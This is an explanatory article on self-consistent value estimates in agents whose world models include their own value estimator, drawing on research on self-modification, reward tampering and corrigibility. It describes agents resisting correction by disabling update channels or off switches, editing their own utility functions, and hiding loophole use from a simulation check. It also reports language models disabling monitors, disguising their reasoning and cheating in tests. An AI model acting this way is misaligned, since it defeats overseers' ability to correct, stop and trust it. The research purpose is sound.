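# Fixed points in world models that include the agent's own value estimator

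## A forecast of value that changes what it forecasts

A value estimator is the learned part of an artificial agent that forecasts how well things will go from a given situation or under a given plan. An agent that plans uses these forecasts to choose what to do, so a forecast can help cause or prevent the result it predicts. Some agents also have a world model detailed enough to include themselves. These agents have to predict the estimator's own causes and effects, including how training, designers or the agent itself will later change it. A natural requirement for such an estimate is that it still be correct after its own effects have occurred. An estimate that meets this requirement is a fixed point, the mathematical term for an input that a function returns unchanged.

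### Reward, value and the world model

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from numerical feedback. In the standard setup, described in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent chooses an action, its environment responds with an observation, and a single number, the reward, scores what just happened. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Later rewards count for less because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, Murphy calculates that a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away.

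The value of a situation is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on if it follows its policy. Everything after the next step already has a value of its own, so the total splits in two:

value now = reward + γ × value next

When chance plays a part, the right-hand side is an average over the possible next situations. If γ = 0.9, the reward now is 0.1 and the next situation is worth 0.8, then the present situation is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. An agent rarely knows the true value of the next situation, so it learns an estimate and uses that to plan.

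The world model predicts what will follow from an action, and the value estimator then rates the predicted result. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes an agent that works this way. In one of its simulated tasks, which involves mixing paint, the world model predicts that the command to mix the bowl will turn yellow and red into orange, and that a command to focus on orange paint will fail and leave the bowl unchanged. A separate value estimator, usually called a critic when it guides a policy, then gives the higher value to the outcome with orange paint. The reward is 1 if the agent completes the task within 40 actions and 0 otherwise.

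Rewards are based on a standard of what counts as a good outcome. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) write this standard as a utility function, which gives every history of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning is the special case in which the score equals the latest reward, and the recursion above holds with utility in place of reward. The utility function defines what counts as good, and the value estimator gives a forecast, which can be wrong, of how much of it is still to come. Designers can choose a utility function poorly, but events cannot prove it false because it isn't a forecast.

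### The estimator and the agent's picture of it

A warehouse robot might have a utility function that assigns 1 to a parcel that arrives on time and 0 to a late one. Its value estimator is a neural network that takes a planned route and outputs a number, such as 0.7 for the route through the loading bay. The robot uses these numbers directly in planning and chooses the route with the highest one. Its world model may also contain a description of the network, for instance that it rates the loading bay route at about 0.7 and will rate it nearer 0.5 after Friday's retraining. This description is a belief about the network, and it can be wrong or out of date while the network still outputs 0.7 and the robot still drives through the bay.

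Designers who confuse using an evaluator with predicting its output can build an agent with the wrong goal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent with a built-in box that issues rewards. If the agent's goal is a high output from the box, then hacking the box is an excellent plan, because the world model correctly predicts a high output afterwards. If the agent instead uses the box as it now stands to evaluate the predicted outcome of each plan, the hacking plan scores badly by the box's present standard.

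A simple agent doesn't need to model its own value estimator. The paint-mixing agent's world model takes in the task, the history so far and a candidate command, and predicts the next observation but not the estimator. This is good enough as long as nothing the agent needs to predict depends on the estimator, but over longer periods something usually does. The warehouse robot's location next week depends on the routes it will choose that week, which depend on the estimator it will be running then, which depends on every edit made in between. (An edit is any later change to the value estimator or the utility function, whether by training, by designers or by the agent's own action.) A world model that leaves out the estimator will mispredict the robot's own future and anything the robot affects.

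Demski and Garrabrant make the general case with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he can treat as a function from button presses to pixels. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is part of the world she acts on and made of the same stuff, and her future self is another part of her surroundings. Researchers call agents in Emmy's position embedded. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) applies the point to agents with bodies, whose world models have to represent them as subsystems of the world. These models therefore cannot treat sensors and motors as fixed and perfectly reliable, and they have to predict whether the agent will remain able to act and learn.

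*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) now gives a formal version too. It defines agents whose hypotheses are about whole "universes", each of which describes how the agent, its learning process and its environment evolve together. Such an agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. The paper notes that today's agents built on foundation models, large networks first trained to predict broad data, also predict actions and observations jointly, which makes the embedded picture less unusual than it sounds.

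A complete self-model would have to contain a model of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, replies that there is no circularity, because an agent with a limited history and limited resources will only ever learn approximate models of its environment and of itself. This resolves the infinite regress but does not remove the causal loop. The agent's running estimate changes what happens however crudely the agent models it, and an agent with a crude model forecasts that change badly.

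### How an estimate moves its own target

An agent's value estimates affect the values they forecast most directly through the agent's own actions. An agent that follows its estimates greedily takes whichever action has the highest estimate. Murphy defines the value of a situation as its value under a particular policy, and here the policy depends on the estimates, so changing the estimates can change both the policy and the correct value. A forecast can also change what it forecasts through other people's actions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such forecasts, gives the example of a navigation system that shows the fastest route home after a concert. The crowd takes that route, and it is no longer the fastest.

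An estimate also affects the data used in the next round of training. Murphy notes that agents that learn a world model often use a partly learned policy to choose which data to collect for improving the model. If a robot's estimator rates the loading bay too low, the robot stays away and gathers no evidence that the rating is wrong. If the rating is too high, the robot enters the bay and its experience there exposes the error. Predictions influence later data in lending too. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, a bank uses a model to predict which customers will default. Customers with a high predicted risk may have to pay higher interest, which makes default more likely, and others change their payment patterns because they know the bank is using a model to assess them. The bank then trains its next model on records that the previous model's predictions influenced.

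Finally, an estimator's outputs can affect whether its designers change it. If the robot's estimator gives low values for night deliveries, its designers may collect more night data and retrain it, or replace it. If the values are high, they may leave it alone. Similarly, American school districts that forecast which students will graduate give extra help to students with low forecasts, with the aim of making those forecasts false.

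The agent can also do the editing itself. Everitt and colleagues model each action as an ordinary act in the world combined with a choice of the policy or utility function for the next step. Their examples range from a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. An agent that ranks such actions by estimated value uses its current estimator to choose its next one.

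### The reaction map and its fixed points

A single function, the reaction map g, describes all of this influence. It takes each estimate v to the value g(v) that results once the agent has reported v and everyone has acted on it. The situation, the utility function, and how the agent and the people around it respond to estimates are held fixed. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses the simplest form of this idea, in which a forecast for a yes-or-no event leads to a new true probability of that event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) extends it to any finite number of outcomes, using a function that takes a reported probability distribution to the beliefs the forecaster holds given that report. If the forecaster is unsure how the world will react, the function averages over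 the possibilities.

A fixed point, or self-consistent estimate, is a v with g(v) = v. Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as the standard of honesty for forecasts of this kind, because if g(v) can be far from v, someone who reads v learns little about what is going to happen.

Back in the warehouse, suppose that the robot can reserve the loading bay in advance and that its planner does so more often the better the route looks, namely with probability v. With a reservation the parcel arrives on time in 70% of cases, without one in 20%. Leaving discounting aside, the value of the route is then

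g(v) = 0.7v + 0.2(1 − v) = 0.2 + 0.5v

An estimate of 0 leads to a value of 0.2, so it was too low. An estimate of 0.8 leads to a value of 0.6, so it was too high. An accurate estimate must satisfy v = 0.2 + 0.5v, which gives v = 0.4. This is the only solution, because the gap g(v) − v = 0.2 − 0.5v is positive below 0.4 and negative above it. The route has no value independent of the estimate, because its value depends on how often the robot reserves the bay, and that depends on the estimate. An estimate of 1 would produce a better result than 0.4, because the robot would reserve every time and raise the value to 0.7, but the estimate would be wrong by 0.3.

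If the parcel is always on time with a reservation and never on time without one, the reaction map becomes g(v) = v, and every estimate is a fixed point. A robot with an estimate of 0.1 reserves the bay one time in ten and delivers on time one time in ten. A robot with an estimate of 0.9 does both nine times in ten, so its estimate is just as accurate. Even a long delivery record will match whichever estimate the robot started with, because nothing about the warehouse favors one estimate over another.

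A graph of g shows its fixed points. The horizontal axis is the estimate v and the vertical axis is the resulting value g(v), both running from 0 to 1. The estimate and the result are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so the fixed points are where the graph of g meets that diagonal. The line g(v) = 0.2 + 0.5v starts above the diagonal at a height of 0.2, climbs half as steeply, crosses it at 0.4 and ends below it at 0.7. The line g(v) = v is the diagonal itself, so every estimate from 0 to 1 is a fixed point.

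A curve can cross the diagonal more than once. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The curve of the run's actual probability against the forecast meets the diagonal at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. It lies below the diagonal between 0.1 and 0.6, where a forecast of 0.3 produces a run with a probability of about 0.25, and above it between 0.6 and 0.9, where a forecast of 0.8 produces a probability of about 0.82.

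A graph with a jump can miss the diagonal. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of an unfinished road while the builders look at the map and build the road to make the map wrong. In the warehouse, a dispatcher could do the same by blocking the bay whenever the estimate is 0.5 or more and clearing it whenever the estimate is lower. Then g drops from 1 to 0 at 0.5, and no estimate comes true.

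Four questions follow from these pictures.

- What should the estimator forecast? It could be the value that follows given the estimate's own influence, or the value that would follow if the estimate went unused. If edits can reach the utility function too, someone also has to say which version of it does the measuring.
- Does a fixed point exist? The dispatcher shows that it may not, though an unbroken curve from the range 0 to 1 into itself must meet the diagonal somewhere.
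- Will learning reach it? If designers keep resetting the robot's estimate to the value it last produced, 0.8 becomes 0.6, then 0.5, then 0.45, and closes in on 0.4. The same procedure applied to the bank forecast moves away from 0.6, down toward 0.1 from a start at 0.59 and up toward 0.9 from a start at 0.61.
- Is it safe? Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 for the bank run are equally accurate, and the bank's depositors would much rather have the first.

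## Whose standards count when an agent can change itself

Suppose the warehouse robot could rewrite its utility function so that late parcels also score 1. An estimate of 1 for every route would then be correct, because the new function scores every delivery at 1. But some parcels would still be late, so the estimate would be wrong under the old function. The reaction map g therefore has no definite output until someone decides which utility function to use to score the result. Everitt and colleagues analyzed the options in their 2016 paper, for agents that can make any change to themselves at any time.

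### Actions that choose the next agent

In this model, each time the agent acts in the world, it also chooses its next policy or utility function. An agent that changes its utility function then follows the policy that is best according to the new one, so its behavior changes too. An agent that always chooses its current policy or utility function never modifies itself.

An action cannot contain a whole policy, only a name for one, such as the text of a computer program. A policy assigns an action to every possible history, and there are always more policies than actions, so some policies have no name. This is harmless, because we can always add a name for an optimal policy.

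The model depends on one strong assumption, which Everitt and colleagues call modification independence: neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about the world may depend on which edits the agent has made. Utility functions therefore can't penalize self-modification itself, which leaves room for useful edits such as a rewrite that makes the code faster. But the assumption excludes anyone who inspects the agent's internal workings and reacts to them, such as the designers who retrain the warehouse robot when its estimates for night deliveries look too low.

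Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here. A program whose value estimates change with experience still uses the same rule to map histories to actions, so changes that only improve its predictions don't change the standard it judges by.

### Three ways to count the future

An agent that can edit itself needs a version of the recursion "value now = utility + γ × value next" that settles two things: which utility function scores each step, and which policy acts in the later ones. Write u for the agent's present utility function and u′ for the one its action picks, π for its present policy and π′ for the one its action picks. Leaving out the averages over chance, the three candidates are:

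hedonistic value = u′ + γ × (hedonistic value next, with π still acting)

ignorant value = u + γ × (ignorant value next, with π still acting)

realistic value = u + γ × (realistic value next, with π′ acting)

In the ignorant and realistic versions, the agent scores every later step with its current utility function, u. In the hedonistic version, it scores each step with whichever utility function it has just picked, so it aims to do well by the standards it will have later.

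"Ignorant" describes how the value function is calculated, not necessarily what the agent knows. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could have a world model that describes self-modification accurately and still plan with the ignorant value function. Including the value estimator in the world model is not enough if the planner never uses that part of the model.

Their running example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. It finds a bug that lets a typed command replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ = 0.9, so a constant score of c per step is worth c/(1 − 0.9) = 10c in total, and suppose honest play earns 0.5 a step. After the edit, the agent has no reason to play well, and its later play is worth only 0.1 a step by its original utility function. Making the edit doesn't reduce its reward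 in that step, since it can make a normal move at the same time.

| Value function | Who scores later steps | Who acts in later steps | Value of honest play | Value of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function of the time | Present policy | 5 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| Ignorant | Present utility function | Present policy | 5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5 |
| Realistic | Present utility function | Next policy | 5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 |

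The hedonistic agent makes the edit, the realistic agent does not, and the ignorant agent has no preference. If the ignorant agent makes the edit, its forecast of 5 is wrong by 3.6, because its later play will be worth 1.4 in total by the standard it used. The hedonistic agent's forecast of 10 comes true by the new standard. That forecast is a fixed point, so requiring self-consistency does not stop the chess agent from abandoning chess.

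### What the theorems prove

Everitt and colleagues judge all three agents by the original utility function, applied to what the agents' successive policies actually do. Their Theorem 14 shows that a hedonistic agent's policy is optimal from every history if it always picks the utility function "always 1", whatever it does in the world. No utility function in the model gives more than 1 per step, so no policy can have a hedonistic value above 1/(1 − γ), and this policy reaches that maximum. The same result holds even for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its later policies. The edited agent may not care whether anyone shuts it down. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to collect its 1s and is hard to stop.

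Theorem 15 compares two policies that differ only in one edit and make the same move at that step. The agent's beliefs do not depend on edits, and the ignorant calculation assumes that the present policy will act from then on in either case. Corresponding terms in the two sums are therefore equal, so the two policies have the same value. An ignorant agent can break the tie either way, and one of the available edits may wreck its own circuits.

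By Theorem 16, if the agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor policy that would act worse after at least one possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero, this flaw lowers the expected value of choosing that successor. Pairing the same action with the first policy would have a strictly higher expected value. An optimal agent would therefore not choose the flawed successor, so its next policy also acts optimally, and the same argument applies at each later step.

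The guarantee is "on-policy", meaning it covers only the actions the agent actually takes. A successor program could play absurdly in positions that arise from an opening the agent never chooses, because the agent doesn't expect this flaw to lower its utility. If a human operator took over for a few moves and steered the game into such a position, Theorem 16 would not guarantee anything about the moves that followed. The guarantee also doesn't cover the inputs to the utility function. The realistic chess agent will not switch to "always 1", but it might still tamper with the chess program so that the program reports wins.

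Hibbard had already proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent will never modify itself if it does so only for a strict gain in value. Everitt and colleagues note that this is also true of ignorant agents, since they never see any gain in modifying themselves. Theorem 16 holds however the agent breaks ties, which is more useful if the concern is safety.

The theorem requires a perfect optimizer. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents whose choices may fall short of the best available value by up to ε. After t steps of self-modification, such an agent's loss from then on can reach ε/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound reaches the maximum of 10 by step 67. Discounting causes this growth, because a large flaw in a distant successor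 reduces present value only slightly and so fits within the permitted error. A perfect optimizer with an error of the same size in its utility function loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) = 0.2, however long it runs. These are worst cases rather than forecasts, but they show that a nearly rational agent is not necessarily nearly safe when it can modify itself.

It is also unclear how far results of this kind carry over to agents that run inside the environment they reason about. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers reflective AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power whose possible environments can include agents like itself, but leaves its treatment of recursive self-improvement open.

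### Goal preservation and its price

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently intelligent system will try to keep its goals, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. Comparing the three value functions shows that this argument requires the agent to anticipate how an edit will change its later behavior and to judge that behavior by its present utility function. The ignorant agent doesn't anticipate the change, and the hedonistic agent doesn't judge the behavior by its present utility function.

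Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025) that rationality does not require an agent to meet both standards. They object that dropping a goal does not make an agent fail to pursue the goals it has, so means-end rationality cannot forbid the change. This is compatible with Theorem 16, which is about agents that already maximize realistic value. The objection matters for predictions about AI systems whose designers never chose a value function.

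Where goal preservation holds, it also protects mistaken goals. Suppose the chess agent's designers realize that its utility function is wrong and are about to replace it. By the old standard, play under the replacement will be worth 0.1 a step, so accepting the correction has a realistic value of 1.4, the same as the edit to "always 1". The agent could instead spend one move disabling the update channel, earn nothing in that step and then play on as before, for a value of 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so it disables the channel. The formal model has no designers who edit the agent, but Everitt and colleagues also conclude that a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct its utility function.

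*The Veto Variable* (2026) extends the point to everything that sets the agent's goals, including the people who specify and enforce them. All of this becomes part of the environment the agent can shape. How hard an agent would push depends on what it would have to give up. The chess agent gains 5 − 1.4 = 3.6 by blocking the update, so a method that required it to give up more than that would not be worthwhile. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a related doubt about the general argument from useful subgoals to shutdown resistance. Self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals taken together, so the argument needs substantial further assumptions.

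Two other problems concern learning. Some designs start the agent with a provisional utility function and revise it as evidence about human values comes in. Each revision is a loss under the provisional function, so a realistic agent wants to turn itself into one that no longer learns values. Many designs also make the agent occasionally try actions that seem inferior, in case its world model is wrong. This exploration usually lowers expected utility under the agent's current beliefs, so a realistic agent may remove it.

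A version of this problem can arise even if the agent's goals never change. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers agents that edit themselves whenever they can prove that the edit immediately raises their utility. For instance, an edit may enlarge the range of models the agent can learn, which lets it fit its existing data better. If that range grows without limit, the agent can lose the statistical conditions that make learning from finite data possible. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this result to human oversight, arguing that designers may still be able to send corrections to an agent that no longer generalizes from them.

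### Planning as if no edit will come

One response to the problem of resistance is to use the ignorant value function deliberately. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) examine agents that score simulated futures with their current reward function. Some of these agents, which are the realistic agents under a new name, take into account that their reward function may later change. Others plan as if their current reward function will guide all their future actions, so they have no reason to protect or change it.

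A small grid world shows the difference. The agent is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly favors rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. On two tiles, the agent can also change its rewards for rocks and diamonds itself.

- A standard agent that maximizes whatever reward it receives sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.
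- An agent that allows for later changes avoids both the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks.
- An agent that plans as if nothing will change makes no detour in either direction. It passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

The indifference that looked like a defect in Theorem 15 makes correction possible here. It is still a defect when the change is accidental, so the 2019 paper leaves designers to decide whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from damage or that the user can change it.

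The result also requires the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions, and to score states of the world rather than later reward functions. If people can see the reward function, the agent may have a reason to alter it, for example to convince them that the agent will cooperate. An estimator whose outputs people read and act on is not private, so the guarantee does not cover the loop described in the previous section.

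Some common learning algorithms ignore interventions even though nobody designed them to. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied what happens when something, such as a supervisor or physical damage, replaces the action an agent's policy chose. Q-learning, one such algorithm, updates each estimate toward the reward plus γ times the highest estimate at the next step. This update assumes the agent will be free to take its best action next, even if a supervisor might override it. They prove that if Q-learning keeps trying every action in every state, it converges to the values that would be correct without interventions.

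Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the estimate for the next action instead of the highest estimate. When a supervisor can intervene, the next action can be either the one the policy chose or the one that was carried out. If the update uses the chosen action ("virtual Sarsa"), the algorithm reaches the same result as Q-learning. If it uses the action carried out ("empirical Sarsa"), the estimates account for future interventions but not for one in the present step, and the equations that define the algorithm's goal can have no solution. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, account for every intervention.

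The experiments matched the theory. In one grid world, a supervisor might halt the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but its moves then became largely random. None of the four algorithms behaved well in both worlds. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch.

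A third test gave the agents a task with a loophole that paid extra reward. If an agent chose to do the task for real, a supervisor first ran its policy in simulation and aborted the real attempt if the simulated agent used the loophole. Q-learning tried to use the loophole both in simulation and in reality, and was caught every time. Empirical Sarsa learned to choose the simulation, where nobody intervened. The evolution strategy earned the most reward by behaving well in simulation and then using the loophole in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents that got caught arguably preferable, since their failures show the overseer that the reward function is flawed.

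All of these experiments modify actions but keep the reward function fixed. They show which future policy an algorithm in effect assumes, but not which utility function it would use if its rewards could change. The 2019 paper tentatively suggests that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to its reward function and that some forms of Sarsa may naturally account for them.

### Learning a standard that the agent cannot steer

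Another reply is to let the agent expect its standard to change but remove its control over the direction of the change. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends to explain the difficulty. Becoming a banker is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it scores higher by asking the mother. This is true even if asking her loses the child 1 point, since 10 − 1 = 9 still beats 1. Yet a would-be banker and a would-be doctor would both be 1 point better off if the child had asked the father and still become a banker. The child is making the hedonistic calculation again, but it changes its standard by learning instead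 of editing.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can shift the average reward function it expects to learn. An agent can still manipulate a process that isn't riggable. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

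The stronger requirement is that the learning process be uninfluenceable, meaning that facts about the environment determine the right reward function and the agent's observations only reveal those facts. If the parents are sure to agree, the agent can't change the answer by choosing which one to ask. Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable with a counterfactual. For example, an agent told to maximize the reward function that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write it itself. If it is told to maximize the reward function that would have been written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own.

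In a simulated version of the career example, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The ordinary learner avoided asking, which left the question formally undecided, and went for the banker's money. Its expected reward was 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the correct reward function. The counterfactual learner went straight to the doctor's stethoscope and earned 0.9.

People usually want to adjust a learning process while it runs, but Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process which allows this will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid that, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues note that an agent which learns its intended reward function from user data depends on the designers' assumptions about what the data mean. If those assumptions are wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as noise.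 A counterfactual learner may ignore a real update that would not have occurred in the imagined world. As a compromise, they suggest an agent that learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as if the learning process will never change, so that people can still replace it.

Engineers can also assume that the agent cannot change the standard it is judged by. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) analyzes language-model agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and code while the underlying model stays frozen. It scores every version on the same distribution of user tasks, which does not depend on the agent. This assumption is reasonable for a benchmark but less so for a deployed product whose users change what they ask for as the agent changes.

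### Rewarding the forecast of a refusal

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) uses an agent's value estimates to counter its resistance to goal updates. With each action, the agent can also choose to accept updates to its goal or refuse them without penalty. Its reward for an action is the value expected under the original goal if the agent took that action and refused updates, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts them. The discount factor is 0, so the agent cares only about this immediate reward, which it receives after choosing the action but before carrying it out.

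Under the original goal, when the chess agent faces a correction, playing on and refusing it has a value of 5, and spending a move to disable the channel has a value of 4.5. Under the transformed goal, the rewards are 5 for playing on and refusing, 5 + δ for playing on and accepting, and at most 4.5 + δ for disabling the channel, so the agent plays on and accepts. Hudson proves that the transformed goal does not reduce performance before the first update request, provided that the environment responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal. Hudson also proves that the agent has no incentive to alter its own goal, because it receives the reward for making an edit before the edit takes effect.

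Hudson tested the idea on three language models using only prompts. The coding tasks could be passed only by cheating, and the models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When models could disable the monitor, those with the ordinary goal did so 73% of the time, compared with 1% for those with the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%, but models with the transformed goal still cheated in 92% of cases. The transformation makes an agent accept correction of a bad goal but doesn't improve the goal in the meantime, so it helps only if someone notices the problem before the damage is done. It also relies on every way of blocking updates leaving the agent at least slightly worse off, and on a value estimator that can forecast refusals the agent is trained never to make.

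## Learning from one's own later estimates

Suppose training changes the warehouse robot's value estimator but not its utility function. Its forecasts of value can change every day, but each is still right or wrong by the same standard. The robot needs something to check its forecasts against, and outcomes can take a long time to arrive. Many learning agents therefore correct an early estimate with a later one of their own. This works well if the later estimate contains new evidence. Otherwise, the estimates can remain consistent with each other and still be wrong.

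### The next estimate as a target

The usual method is temporal-difference learning. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gave the first formal theory of the method and illustrated it with a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. The forecaster gives a 50% chance on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional learning method waits until Saturday and compares both forecasts with the weather. A temporal-difference method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday, because Tuesday's forecast is higher. In the simplest version, only the last forecast before Saturday is adjusted toward the actual weather.

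For an agent that receives rewards, one update goes as follows. The agent looks up its estimate for the present situation, acts, and observes the reward and the next situation. It looks up its estimate for that next situation too, and computes reward + γ × next estimate. This is the target. The agent then moves the old estimate part of the way toward it:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (target − old estimate)

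The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* applies the rule to a drive home, with elapsed minutes in place of rewards and no discounting. The driver revises the forecast at each stage, and the whole drive takes 43 minutes.

| Stage of the drive | Predicted total (minutes) | Correction toward the next forecast | Correction toward the actual 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | 30 | +10 | +13 |
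| Reaching the car, in rain | 40 | −5 | +3 |
| Leaving the highway | 35 | +5 | +8 |
| Behind a slow truck | 40 | +3 | +3 |
| Entering the home street | 43 | 0 | 0 |

The forecast made at the car was 3 minutes too short, yet temporal-difference learning shortens it further, because the highway went well and the next forecast was even shorter. A single update can therefore move an estimate away from the true value, but over many drives the effects of fast highways and slow trucks average out.

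The method works best when the later estimates draw on more experience than the earlier ones. If the driver moves to a new office but joins the highway at the same place, the forecast from the highway onward already reflects years of driving, so it is a better target for the estimate made in the new parking lot than the outcome of one trip.

Rewards make the estimates depend on the world. If a situation always leads back to itself with a reward of 0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, a consistent estimate v must satisfy v = 0.1 + 0.9v, so v = 1. Without the reward and the discounting, the condition would be v = v, which any number satisfies.

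### A predictor that supplies its own target

Steven Byrnes, who researches how brain-like AI might work, hypothesizes that the brain contains many circuits that learn partly from outside signals and partly from themselves. Byrnes thinks the indirect evidence favors this hypothesis but does not claim to have proved it. Byrnes has reasoned through the toy version below but has not simulated it.

The core of the circuit is a short-term predictor, which learns to output what its supervisory signal will be, say, 0.3 seconds later. In the toy version, the signal controls the production of digestive enzymes, and a switch determines where the signal comes from.

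- In override mode, it comes from hardwired circuitry outside the predictor. If the animal is eating and has too few enzymes, the circuitry orders more, whatever the predictor outputs. If enzymes have been flowing for a long time and no food has come, it orders a stop. The predictor learns from the difference between its output and the order.
- In defer-to-predictor mode, the circuitry passes the predictor's output on as the order, and the same output comes back as the supervisory signal.

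While the animal's situation stays the same, the second mode produces no error and no learning. A worm digging through uniform sand could predict a meal or no meal, and either prediction would confirm itself. When the situation changes, the new output becomes the target for the output 0.3 seconds earlier, much as in the drive home. After enough experience, the predictor outputs its best guess of the next override, even if that override is far off.

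This look-ahead can grow by more than 0.3 seconds at a time. The thought "I'm getting lunch" stays active from the bus ride to the first bite, and the predictor applies the same function to it throughout. A correction at the first bite therefore also changes the predictor's output on the bus.

Byrnes treats the brain's value estimator as one of these circuits. For example, someone who feels cold goes upstairs to fetch a sweater. Nothing pleasant happens for 30 seconds, but the estimator's favorable estimate is enough to keep the person walking. Once the sweater is on, the pleasure of wearing it overrides the estimate. Unlike the value function in textbook reinforcement learning, this estimator predicts the next override instead of a discounted sum of all later rewards.

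Exposure therapy may work through the same switch. In Byrnes's reading, a person at the top of a tall ladder stays terrified for many minutes because the fear response keeps confirming the prediction that caused it. Eventually the hardwired circuitry overrides the taxing fear response, and the predictor learns from that override.

Overrides can be poor evidence. Someone lying in bed can laugh at a remembered joke, and the pleasure trains the predictor although nothing has happened in the outside world. In defer-to-predictor mode, a predictor with an internal clock could also produce an output that repeats exactly every 0.3 seconds without ever generating an error. Byrnes doubts that brains do this, because people's goosebumps don't come and go several times a second.

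### How much outside evidence it takes

A one-line model shows how the two modes combine. A grounding signal is evidence about value that does not depend on the estimator's own output. Let r be the true value and q the share of the grounding signal in the target, with the estimator's own output making up the rest. If each update moves the estimate all the way to the target, then

v′ = (1 − q)v + qr

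Subtracting r from both sides gives v′ − r = (1 − q)(v − r), so each update multiplies the error by 1 − q. With r = 0.3 and q = 0.2, an estimate of 0.7 goes to 0.62, then to 0.556, and reaches about 0.34 after ten updates. With q = 0.02, it takes about 110 updates to reach 0.34.

A fixed point of the update satisfies q(v − r) = 0. If q > 0, the only fixed point is v = r, so even a small share of outside evidence is enough to bring the estimate to r in the long run. If q = 0, every v is a fixed point.

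This loop differs from the warehouse example, where parcels arrived on time exactly when the robot had reserved the bay. There, the estimate changed the outcome, and every estimate was accurate. Here, the route is worth 0.3 whatever the robot believes, so the reaction map is g(v) = 0.3 and has a single fixed point. The estimate affects only the training signal. At q = 0, a robot with an estimate of 0.7 is wrong by 0.4, but its training never reveals the error because the signal copies the estimate.

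The model also assumes an accurate grounding signal. If that signal averages 0.5 instead of 0.3, the estimate settles at 0.5. It assumes a constant q too, although a low estimate can keep the robot away from the evidence.

### When a later estimate deserves trust

Temporal-difference learning updates an estimate only once the later estimate is available. An agent whose world model includes its value estimator can sometimes predict that later estimate. On Thursday, the warehouse robot rates the loading bay route at 0.7 but expects to rate it at 0.5 after Friday's retraining. Should it already use 0.5?

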